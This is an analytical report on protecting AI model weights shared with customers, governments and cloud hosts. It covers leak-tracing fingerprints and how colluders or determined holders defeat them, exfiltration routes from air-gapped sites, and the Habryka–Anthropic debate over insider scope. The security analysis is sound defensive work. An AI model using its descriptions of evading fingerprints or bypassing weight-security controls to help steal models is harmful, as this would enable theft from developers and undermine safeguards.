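Mensch called the leaked copy watermarked but did not describe the mark. If every copy carried the same mark, it could prove only that the model was Mistral's. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), discussing both LLaMA and Miqu in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, point out that proof of ownership shows that somebody broke the licence but not who did. To trace a leak, the developer needs a different watermark in each recipient's copy and a private list of who received which mark.

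Mensch knew within three days that the leaker worked for a customer. He may have learned this from a watermark identifying the recipient, from a confession, or from knowing that only one customer had that version.

A model's owner can mark a copy by training it to give secret answers to certain prompts. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, start with an ordinary-looking English prompt and list the words the model might produce next, in order of probability. They skip the most likely words, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. They then train the copy to give the resulting answer, which is sensible but unusual. To test a suspicious model, the owner sends the prompts and counts the matches. A model without this training has at most a one in three chance of matching each random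 choice, so 20 matches out of 20 would happen by luck less than once in three billion tries.

Nasery and colleagues fitted 24,576 of these fingerprints into a model of 8 billion weights without much loss of quality. The large number matters because recipients may collude. If every fingerprint were unique to one copy, two recipients could run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the two disagreed. So Nasery and colleagues give each fingerprint to a random selection of about 24 per cent of the copies. With 2,048 fingerprints, any three copies share about 29. Three colluders' copies agree on those 29, so the colluders answer and expose themselves. An innocent recipient's copy carries only about seven of the 29.

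*EmbTracker* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that several organisations train jointly. It gives each participant's copy its own trigger phrase, and the owner tries all the triggers on a leaked model to see which one works.

The owner can check secret answers through an interface, without having the file. Other marks are in the model's weights, and *LineageMark* (2026) calls these white-box marks because reading them requires access to the model's internals. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, put their mark in the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each word or part of a word the model knows. For each user, they choose 50 places in the table and adjust the numbers there so that a secret calculation comes out close to zero. The calculation uses products of weights that stay the same if someone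 reorders or rescales the model's internal parts.

To read the mark, the owner repeats the calculation with each user's key and compares the results with those of random keys. A place counts as a hit if the user's key ranks in the top fifth. A wrong user's key should score about ten hits out of 50 by chance, and Guo and colleagues require 30 for a match. They calculate that even with 100,000 users, the risk of any wrong user reaching 30 is 0.007 per cent.

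Liu and colleagues designed their scheme for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In a marked copy, each of 16 secret trigger phrases pushes the router towards one of four chosen experts. The 16 choices form the recipient's code, so about 4.3 billion codes are possible. The developer trains 64 small adjustments once and then adds a different set of 16 to each copy, so adding a customer requires no extra training. Marked copies kept 96.9 per cent of the original models' accuracy on average, though one model's score on school mathematics fell from 67.4 to 62.7 per cent, which a customer might notice.

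### Quantised, retrained, merged, averaged

A mark has to survive later changes to the copy, even those not intended to remove it. Miqu's users quantised, retrained and merged the model to make it more useful. The two schemes that read marks from the weights perform well against most of these changes.

| Change to the copy | Guo and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 100% detection at 8 and 4 bits, except 84% for one small model at 4 bits | 100% at 3 bits, and at 2 bits with two of three methods |
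| Fine-tuning | 98.8% to 99.96% (calculated from the share of places that still register) | at least 98% of code symbols |
| Recipients averaging their copies | up to 8 colluders detectable at one setting, fewer at others | all of 5 colluders among 10,000 recipients with the 16-symbol code; all of 20 with the largest code |

Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning results deserve more weight than Liu and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 examples, five times over. Liu and colleagues ran only 300 steps with two examples each, and a hobbyist could do more than that in an afternoon. Their headline figure for collusion also makes the method look slightly better than it is. They report finding at least one culprit in a coalition of 100, but there were only 100 recipients, so any name would have been right.

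Secret answers are lost more easily. After fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions, Nasery and colleagues could still read 77 per cent of the fingerprints when they had inserted 1,024, and just over 60 per cent when they had inserted 8,192. Both results far exceed the few dozen matches needed for identification. Collusion is harder to handle. Their method almost always traced one of three colluders, but in their worst-case formula, guaranteeing this for a coalition of five takes nearly 800 times as many fingerprints as for a coalition of three. They argue that large coalitions would be uneconomic, because the members have to run every copy for every question. This holds for a commercial service, but a state that wanted the model for its own use might accept the expense.

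Marks of this kind do not always survive quantisation. *FPEdit* (2025) and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) report that theirs survive almost intact, but *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) names a rival scheme that failed the same kind of test.

Merging does the most damage. It usually means averaging a model's weights with those of a relative, which dilutes any mark that only one of them carries. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) tested GaussMark, which marks a model by slightly shifting its weights according to a secret key. Detection fell from about 89 per cent to about 34 per cent after an even merge, with the threshold set to allow 1 per cent false alarms. *KinGuard* (2026) spreads its fingerprint through a body of knowledge that the model learns, and reports nearly 100 per cent survival in every merge tested. The Miqu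 merge with alternating layers is gentler because it copies whole layers unchanged, probably including any mark inside them.

These figures come mostly from researchers comparing their own methods with others', and the results sometimes conflict. *KinGuard* found an older scheme, Instructional Fingerprinting, unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly erased by merging. In *DNF* (2026), the same scheme kept 100 per cent of its fingerprints after fine-tuning and was robust to merging. The two papers used different base models and training data, so a developer can't assume that a published survival rate applies to its own model.

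Fingerprints are less likely to survive deliberate evasion than ordinary use. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) examined ten fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* and found that a determined holder of the weights could defeat most of them when the checks were made through an interface. Marks in the weights may hold up better, but the developer needs the file to check them. Anyone could download Miqu, but a foreign laboratory that quietly ran a stolen copy on its own machines would give the developer nothing to inspect.

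### What a contract could have done

A watermark does not prevent a leak. The marked file works as well as an unmarked one, and a person who only wants to use the model has no need to remove the mark. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adds some prevention to image generators, but only against collusion. If recipients combine several copies, the resulting model does not work, though each single copy still runs.

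A watermark can deter someone from leaking a file if they know about the mark and expect to face consequences. Whether the Miqu leaker knew is not public. The mark, if it was a recipient mark, did not deter that person, and the lack of any visible penalty gave later leakers no reason to be more cautious. Tracing still has some value after a leak, because the developer can stop supplying the customer and find out how the file got out. But a mark, like the signed link in the LLaMA torrent, identifies whoever received the copy, who may not be the leaker, so finding the leaker depends on the customer's own access logs.

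The terms of Mistral's agreement with its customer are not public either. Early-access agreements normally forbid passing the product on. If this one did, the clause failed because it bound the company, which had nothing to gain from a leak, while the leaker was one enthusiastic employee. The company could presumably discipline that person, and Mistral could presumably sue the company, but a young developer has an obvious motive not to sue its first customers. Mistral would also have had trouble valuing a months-old model built on weights that Meta gives away.

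A contract protects the weights better when it limits what employees can do. An inspection report showing that only four named people can access the weights, and that none of them can attach a memory stick, supports the recipient branch far better than a signed promise of confidentiality.

A developer estimating the chance of a leak should therefore count the people who can copy the weights as well as the organisations that receive them. Five customers with 20 such employees each are 100 potential leakers. The Miqu case is not enough to estimate the leak rate, because outsiders know about this customer through its employee's leak, and nobody has published how many other companies have held private weights without incident.

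### "Distributed quite openly"

Mensch defended Mistral by describing the model as old and saying that the company had "distributed [it] quite openly". If so, the customer's employee gave away something Mistral had never guarded closely, and the case is weak evidence about customers who hold a developer's most valuable weights under strict terms.

Mensch had good reason to play down the leak, and his description is hard to reconcile with his reference to a few selected customers. The model also had value, since anyone who downloaded Miqu got for free much of the capability Mistral was selling in Mistral Medium. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, users' first tests put Miqu level with or ahead of Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, and some tests put it ahead of Mistral Medium.

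Mistral's conduct fits its account. If it had badly wanted the weights back, it would be unlikely to have asked the uploader for a credit. The defence is probably right that Mistral took little care with this copy, so the case is poor evidence about well-guarded copies. It is still good evidence that limiting access to a few business customers, who have a commercial relationship to lose, is not a safeguard by itself.

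Mistral kept distributing model weights after the leak. In May 2025 it released Medium 3, a closed model that customers could run on their own machines with four or more graphics processors (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*). It later made a successor's weights public on Hugging Face, the site where Miqu had appeared (Mistral AI, *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*).

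## OpenAI's models at Los Alamos: copies held by a government

In 2025 OpenAI gave a copy of a leading model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. LLaMA and Miqu had leaked from recipients with no strong reason to guard them. Protecting secrets is a central part of Los Alamos's work, so if any outside organisation can protect weights better than their developer, it is probably one like this.

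### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a January 2025 agreement to work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The o-series models reason through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers from two other nuclear-weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine. On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install the models on Venado and move the machine to "a secure, classified network". The laboratory would therefore have a copy of the weights, not just an account with OpenAI.

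Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a model that OpenAI had put on general sale the month before. It is not public who installed the model, what Microsoft contributed, whether the drives in the briefcases were encrypted, or what happened to the drives afterwards. RAND's warning about forgotten copies applies to these drives because they held another copy of the weights.

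Accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, describes the move as imminent. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August and reports that before then researchers used the system for a wide range of science. If Vox is right about the date, the weights may have spent up to three months on a less restricted network.

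Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory called the network "air-gapped" in these announcements, but Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet. The network probably extends well beyond one building, because the three laboratories are in New Mexico and California. Researchers type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with ChatGPT. Most of them therefore have only an interface, and the people who can copy the file are Venado's administrators. Their number is not public. (OpenAI's announcement mentions about 15,000 scientists, but that figure covers all the national laboratories.)

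The recipient is also not purely governmental, because a private contractor, Triad National Security, runs Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

Little seems to have changed since. In December 2025 OpenAI and the Department of Energy signed a memorandum about further work. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) mentions the Venado deployment without naming a newer model. NNSA (2026) expects two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, but its announcement does not mention OpenAI. Vox reports that supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years, so the laboratory may retire Venado, built in 2024, as early as 2027. Someone will then have to wipe or destroy its copy of the weights, and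 OpenAI will need to know that this was done.

### What an isolated network stops

To steal weights remotely, an attacker has to get into the network and then send a very large file out. An isolated network blocks both steps. A hacker abroad with a stolen password has nothing to log in to, and malware that gets inside has no connection to send the weights out through. This makes the Los Alamos branch strong for a claim about ordinary criminal groups.

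The remaining routes involve people carrying storage devices. The weights arrived in a briefcase and could leave the same way. A one-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket, and someone could walk out with it in ten minutes. Sending the same amount of data over the network would take 285 years under RAND's cap on outgoing data. The laboratory therefore has to control who can attach a drive to Venado and keep track of every drive on the site. Similar controls have failed there before. In October 2006, police searching a home for drugs found classified documents from Los Alamos, some on a memory stick, that a contractor's employee had taken.

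Security clearances reduce the risk from insiders. Government investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and interview people who know the applicant, which is more than a private developer can usually do. But someone who has been cleared may later run into debt, develop a grievance or change their politics.

Every security patch and new model version has to be brought into an isolated network from outside, usually on physical media, and any delivery could contain malware. In 2008 an infected memory stick brought malware into the US military's classified networks. Malware alone would not get the weights out of Los Alamos, but it could help an insider by switching off logging or unlocking a port. If the laboratory reduces this risk by making fewer deliveries, known flaws stay unpatched for longer.

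On a classified network, OpenAI presumably also can't see the traffic to its model, block an account or withdraw the model. The agreement provides for "careful and selective review of use cases" and for safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Those researchers may learn a lot about how the laboratory protects the weights, but they can't publish classified details or share them with uncleared colleagues. OpenAI could therefore have good evidence for this branch of its assurance case but be unable to show it to outsiders, so a reader without a clearance has to rely mostly on the laboratory's reputation.

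### Nineteen months without a known leak

No leak of the Los Alamos copy is publicly known, which makes it the best counter-example so far to the idea that sharing weights with outsiders leads to leaks. Meta shared weights with thousands of recipients and Mistral with a few customers, while OpenAI chose one laboratory with unusually strict vetting. The penalty for a leak would also be harsher than the job loss the Miqu leaker risked, since smuggling files out of a classified system at Los Alamos could lead to prison.

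Some invented numbers show how little such a recipient need cost the developer. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 3 per cent at OpenAI and 0.1 per cent at Los Alamos. The extra copy then adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to the total. (It can't bring the total down, however good the laboratory is, because OpenAI still has its own copies.)

No outsider can confirm a figure like 0.1 per cent, and the clean record barely helps. It covers about 19 months, from May 2025 to the start of December 2026. A laboratory with an 85 per cent chance of losing the weights each year would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that period without a loss. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence, the record rules out only leak rates above roughly 85 per cent a year.

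Even that calculation assumes that the public would hear about a theft. People heard about the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because the leakers posted the files for anyone to download. A foreign intelligence service would keep its copy secret, and if the US government discovered the theft, it might well classify the discovery.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has stolen the weights. If the likely thief is an enthusiast whose leak would become public 95 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 0.3 per cent. If the likely thief is a spy whose theft would become public only 10 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should lower it only to about 4.5 per cent. Los Alamos mainly has to worry about spies, so the absence of a reported theft is very weak evidence that its copies have not been stolen.

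Such a silence can last for decades, as the laboratory's own history shows. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945, and the public learned of it in 1950. Theodore Hall, another physicist on the project, also gave the Soviets bomb secrets, but the public did not find out about him until the mid-1990s.

The attackers may also not have tried very hard to steal o3. OpenAI sold access to the model while the copy was at Los Alamos, and it has since released stronger ones. A spy who got far enough into the laboratory to copy o3 would probably rather have the weapons data. The record is therefore weak evidence of how well the laboratory would protect an unreleased model that foreign states badly wanted.

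A better reason for confidence is that Los Alamos already has to maintain guards, clearances and isolated systems to protect nuclear secrets, and these can protect the weights too at little extra cost. A business customer would have to build much of this just to protect another company's weights. The argument applies to other sites that already hold comparable secrets, but not to government departments in general, many of which run ordinary office networks.

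### Closed models in customers' own data centres

Businesses and agencies with weaker security also want to run closed models on their own premises. Google sells its Gemini models for this purpose through Google Distributed Cloud, a package of servers and software installed in the customer's data centre. One version works without a connection to the internet or to Google.

The customer controls the building and can touch the machines, but Google does not intend the customer to be able to read the weights. When Google and the chip maker Nvidia announced the arrangement in April 2025, they offered it with confidential computing, which is meant to keep a machine's operator from reading the data it processes. Nvidia said this protects both the customer's prompts and the developer's model. In such a design, the weights stay encrypted in storage, and the machine decrypts them only inside protected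 memory.

Nobody has publicly mentioned a barrier of this kind on Venado, so the administrators at Los Alamos can presumably read the weights. OpenAI is relying on the laboratory's staff, while Google relies mainly on the hardware. Google has good reason to, because a commercial product may have hundreds of customers and Google can't vet all their staff as the US government vets nuclear scientists. If the barrier works, a customer's administrator who copies the files gets only encrypted data.

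The hardware has to withstand more in a customer's data centre than in Google's own. A dishonest customer can open the machine and work on it for months, and at a disconnected site Google would receive no alert. The protection is therefore more convincing against a careless or bribed administrator than against a state that buys the product to take it apart.

### Access before release

The US government also wants to test models before their release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, decides this after classified tests of the model's hacking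 ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Those partners may also get the model early, so the government could have it well over 30 days before the public does.

It is not publicly known whether government testers get an interface or the weights. The order provides for "access" without defining it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in August that the White House had drawn up the framework in private and considered it complete. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, discussed the agency's plans later that month but did not say which companies were taking part. The trade publication ExecutiveGov adds that Kosiba did not confirm whether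 the NSA had received any unreleased model, and that access could take several forms, including a service hosted by the company.

An older programme provides little further information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their deployment, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) mentions reports that CAISI has been told to stop publishing its findings, so outsiders may learn less about this work in future.

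An interface would be enough for most tests of hacking ability, since testers can send the model tasks and let it use tools. It would also make the 30-day limit easy to enforce, because the developer could close the account on the last day. If the government had the weights, the developer would have to rely on it to delete them.

The NSA has a reason to want the model on its own machines. Its tests are classified, and questions sent to a company's ordinary servers could reveal to the company's staff what the agency is looking for. One compromise would be to run the model in a cloud built for classified work, whose operator would then hold the copy.

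The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk, among other things. The NSA has reason to worry about insiders because Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, took a large number of its secret files in 2013. The requirements are not public, and developers may have limited power to negotiate them. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because in June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. A developer that feels unable to refuse access would also find it hard to demand an inspection of the government's machines.

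The legal publication Lawfare argues that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, does not clearly allow the government to force a developer to disclose a model. A developer that agrees to give its weights to a government agency should add the agency to its assurance case as another holder, with evidence about the agency's controls. If the developer provides only an interface from its existing servers, it creates no new copy to protect.

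## Claude on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds: the dispute over who is an insider

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, customers can use its main commercial Claude models directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models and compete with Anthropic.

In November 2025 a critic argued that this arrangement put Anthropic in breach of its own security policy, and two Anthropic employees replied publicly. Much of the exchange was about whether "insider" in the policy covers people who work for a cloud host. If it does, Anthropic had excluded many of those people from its claim to be well protected; otherwise the claim applied to them, and Anthropic needed evidence for it.

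### The policy of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It applied the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of requirements for protecting weights, to models above certain levels of capability. Under the standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy then sorted the attackers:

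- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- **Out of scope:** state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new kinds of attack from previously unknown software flaws.

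A footnote to "internal employees" excluded some of them. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It put "sophisticated insider risk" out of scope, meaning risk from an insider who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access. It also put risk from insiders whom a state has compromised out of scope.

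The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition depends on access, regardless of skill. An engineer who may request access to the weights is a sophisticated insider even if careless, while a highly skilled hacker in the sales department is a basic one.

Anthropic had widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it released the first model under the standard. The previous version explicitly ruled out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

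Anthropic's reasons concerned how much harm a theft would do. One threshold for the standard was a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Anthropic therefore thought the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the model made little difference. The other threshold was a model's ability to automate AI research, and there Anthropic worried mostly about a model sabotaging work inside the company.

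The LLaMA and Miqu leaks count against the argument about numbers. One person with a copy can post it for everyone, so even a few possible thieves can lead to many users. The argument is stronger when the thief is a rival company, which would want to keep the weights to itself.

The standard also required Anthropic to document how all relevant models would meet the criteria even in a partner's environment with "a different set of safeguards", so securing only its own systems was not enough. But this requirement did not settle which of the partner's staff that environment had to be secure against.

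The "corporate espionage team" scope rule classifies people by their employer and aim, while the "sophisticated insider" rule classifies them by what they can access. A team of Google employees sent to take Claude's weights from a Google data centre could fit both.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the case against Anthropic in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He had sent Anthropic roughly the same text a month or two earlier. He published it on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia to offer Claude through Microsoft's cloud. His argument runs as follows:

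1. Anthropic has promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams that work for its hosts.
2. Claude's weights sit in a large number of ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order its own team to get at the machines, and the team would then have virtually unlimited physical access.
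4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore not well protected against a group that it lists as in scope, and does not meet its commitment.

The argument only needs the theft to be possible, because Anthropic's promise covered classes of attacker, whether or not they had a strong motive. Habryka said he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He wanted to know whether the policy constrained the company at all.

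He also considered whether the exclusion for about ten highly capable non-state groups might cover the hosts. He thought it did not, because a host's team would need no new kind of attack to reach its own machines. And he thought the list would be much longer than ten if companies like Amazon and Google counted as groups with that much offensive capability.

His evidence for where the weights are was that Amazon and Google offer Claude in many of their cloud regions, and that Microsoft was about to offer it too. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a cloud company can sell a model in one region and forward the requests to machines in another, or to machines that somebody else runs. Fewer sites may therefore have a copy than there are regions, and a listing in Microsoft's catalogue does not by itself prove that Microsoft holds the weights.

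Habryka doubted that Anthropic had cameras in these buildings or tamper-proof records of who entered them. Even if it had them, he argued, a host could mislead the company about which machines the cameras covered or where its traffic was going. A host's executives could have access logs changed, or have one new server started in a location that suited them.

The claim that physical access is enough has the least support in the post. Habryka relied on the general difficulty of protecting a machine from someone who can open it, and on a paper in which Anthropic described what data centres would need to resist such access. He took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet meet its recommendations. But a company may publish recommendations that some of its suppliers already follow, so the paper is weak evidence about any particular host.

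In a postscript he suggested that the breach might be much worse at Microsoft, whose data centres he understood to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's. If so, outside attackers might get the weights without an executive's help. He stressed that he was not confident of this.

### What Clinton and Karnofsky answered

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company applies its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said Anthropic had not made exceptions for the deployments Habryka named or said it would treat them differently, and that if it had, he would agree it was in violation. He added that "eventually, we will do so for ASL-4+", apparently meaning that Anthropic will treat cloud deployments differently at higher levels. He said he could not discuss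 specific partnerships.

Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. Habryka said a yes would satisfy him that Anthropic was meeting its commitment, though he would remain somewhat sceptical without details. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Clinton also made a few short comments off the record.

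Clinton's two answers are compatible, but the second weakens the assurance in the first. Anthropic can apply ASL-3 at every host and still have no defence against a host's executives if ASL-3 was never meant to stop them.

Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, clarified his position over several replies. He first said that the May update put Habryka's scenario out of scope, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at the cloud partners. He also found the scenario puzzling, because he did not think these companies had teams with executive backing whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would be likely to approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

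When Habryka objected that "insider" plainly meant someone who works for Anthropic, Karnofsky cited a page by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that defines insiders by authorised access rather than employer. He thought this was a natural category because people with authorised access are hard to defend against for much the same reasons wherever they work, and a company already has selfish reasons to vet them and keep their number small. He allowed that his reading might be unusual and said it was influenced by his view of the threats. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat. He promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy, though he had also come to think that such specific detail was probably a mistake in a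 policy of this kind.

Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders if the term covered anyone with access to machines that process the weights. He and the people he had asked had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition, and that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

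That answer revealed a third reading of the policy, which defined sophisticated insiders by access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves and, even after asking around, was not sure why the policy was worded differently. He counted partners' employees who can physically reach the machines, but have no authorised access to the weights, as in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them and broadly in line with the letter and spirit of the standard, though he said this was not his call and he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He added that an attacker being out of scope did not mean that Anthropic would dismiss a theft by that attacker.

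### Wording, motive and fact

| Who is an "insider"? | Sophisticated insiders, whom the claim excludes | Does the claim cover a host's technician who steals on an executive's order? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees, and at most its contractors (Habryka) | 50 to 100 | Yes |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to machines that process the weights (Habryka's understanding of Anthropic's first replies) | 2,000 to 3,000 | No |
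| People with authorised access to the weights, at Anthropic or a partner (Karnofsky, after clarifying) | No figure, but more inside Anthropic than outside | Yes, unless the technician has authorised access |

The text of the policy fits Habryka's reading best. The definitions are in a footnote to "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation of the May change mentions only employees. The policy's baseline standard also covers suppliers and the workforce separately. Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and none read the policy as Karnofsky did. He was about 75 per cent confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. How the field uses "insider" is less clear. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which suggests there are others, but it rarely mentions any.

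Under the policy, if the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its chief executive or of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and would aim to remove the ambiguity in the next update. Anthropic therefore decided what its own promise meant while its compliance was in question.

Habryka proposed that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major computing providers, find a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Any of these would have improved the claim more than another security measure would, because readers cannot judge the claim without knowing whether the exclusion covers 50 people or 3,000. The number also affects Anthropic's reason for the exclusion, which depended on few people being able to steal the model.

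Karnofsky's clarification removed much of this disagreement. If the claim covers a host's technicians unless they have authorised access, both men think Anthropic promised to withstand most of the people in Habryka's scenario. It is still unclear who at the hosts has authorised access, and Habryka was surprised that anyone might. If senior executives had it, the claim would not cover the people with the strongest commercial motive.

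The companies' motives affect the size of the risk, but not whether Anthropic kept its word. Habryka estimated a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 per cent chance that one of them would, within a year, consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk. No attempt is publicly known, but a company that stole weights would have strong reason to hide it.

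Six per cent is a lot for one branch of an assurance case. If half of such attempts succeeded and all of them targeted Anthropic, hosts alone would add a 3 per cent annual risk of theft.

Habryka defended the estimate in an exchange on X with the entrepreneur Max Hodak. He supposed that 30 per cent of Microsoft's market value depended on having the best model, and that stealing Claude raised its chance of having the best model by ten percentage points. The theft would then be worth 3 per cent of the company's value on average. If the chance of getting caught was 10 per cent, the theft would be worthwhile so long as getting caught cost less than 30 per cent of that value. Habryka compared the theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a fraud he thought was committed for a smaller prize.

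Hodak replied that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony and would send executives to prison, so nobody would decide whether to do it by weighing expected profits. This objection is strong because the gain would go mostly to shareholders, while the executive who gave the order would face prison. Amazon and Google have also invested billions in Anthropic, and the theft would damage those investments. Habryka's 6 per cent seems too high for a theft that a chief executive approves, though nobody has data that could settle it.

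Theft without executive approval may be the more realistic danger. Another commenter pointed out that criminals commonly hack an insider and use that person's access. If sophisticated insiders include a large share of technical staff, it is hard to see how Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime without defending against attacks that use those insiders' accounts. The same applies to a host's administrators, whose accounts could be hacked even if they have no wish to steal anything.

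The factual question, which decides whether Anthropic met its commitment, is whether someone with physical access to a host's machines, but no authorised access to the weights, could get the weights out. The public debate ended with two tentative guesses. Habryka's best guess, after a few dozen hours of thinking about the topic, was that a mildly sophisticated team could do it on a typical machine. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult for people who can merely log in to the same machines, but said he was not confident either. A commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, hardware meant to shut out even Amazon's own staff. Clinton presumably knew more than any of them but could not discuss it.

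### The controls, and who enforces them

When it activated the standard, Anthropic said its approach involved more than 100 security controls. One of the most important is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically, according to Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 protections. A thief who takes over one employee's account still has to deceive or compromise someone else.

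This control works against the people the scope footnote excludes, since anyone who can request access is a sophisticated insider. Anthropic defends against these insiders but does not claim that the defence is good enough. In October 2024, it planned to leave nobody with standing, high-privilege access to the weights, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

The February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls. Anthropic does not publish which of them its hosts enforce, so the right-hand column below is an inference from how such controls normally work in a rented cloud.

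| Control | What it does | Does it rely on the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow any large transfer out of sensitive environments and make it easier to notice | Yes, the host runs the underlying network |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to the weights | Partly, the host's platform has to respect the decision |
| Software allowlisting | Lets only approved programs run on employees' devices | No |
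| Hardware security keys | Make stolen passwords and fake login pages less useful | Mostly no |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved Anthropic devices log in to systems that contain weights | Partly |
| Storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to locations outside Anthropic's perimeter | Yes, through the cloud's own policy system |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | Yes |
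| Network segmentation | Stops an intruder moving from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one | Yes, on rented machines |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual patterns | Partly, the host supplies the logs from its own layers |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials | Yes |

About half of these work only if the host's systems follow Anthropic's instructions. This dependence is normal for a cloud customer, and it probably helps against most attackers, because a large cloud company has more experience building such systems than Anthropic has.

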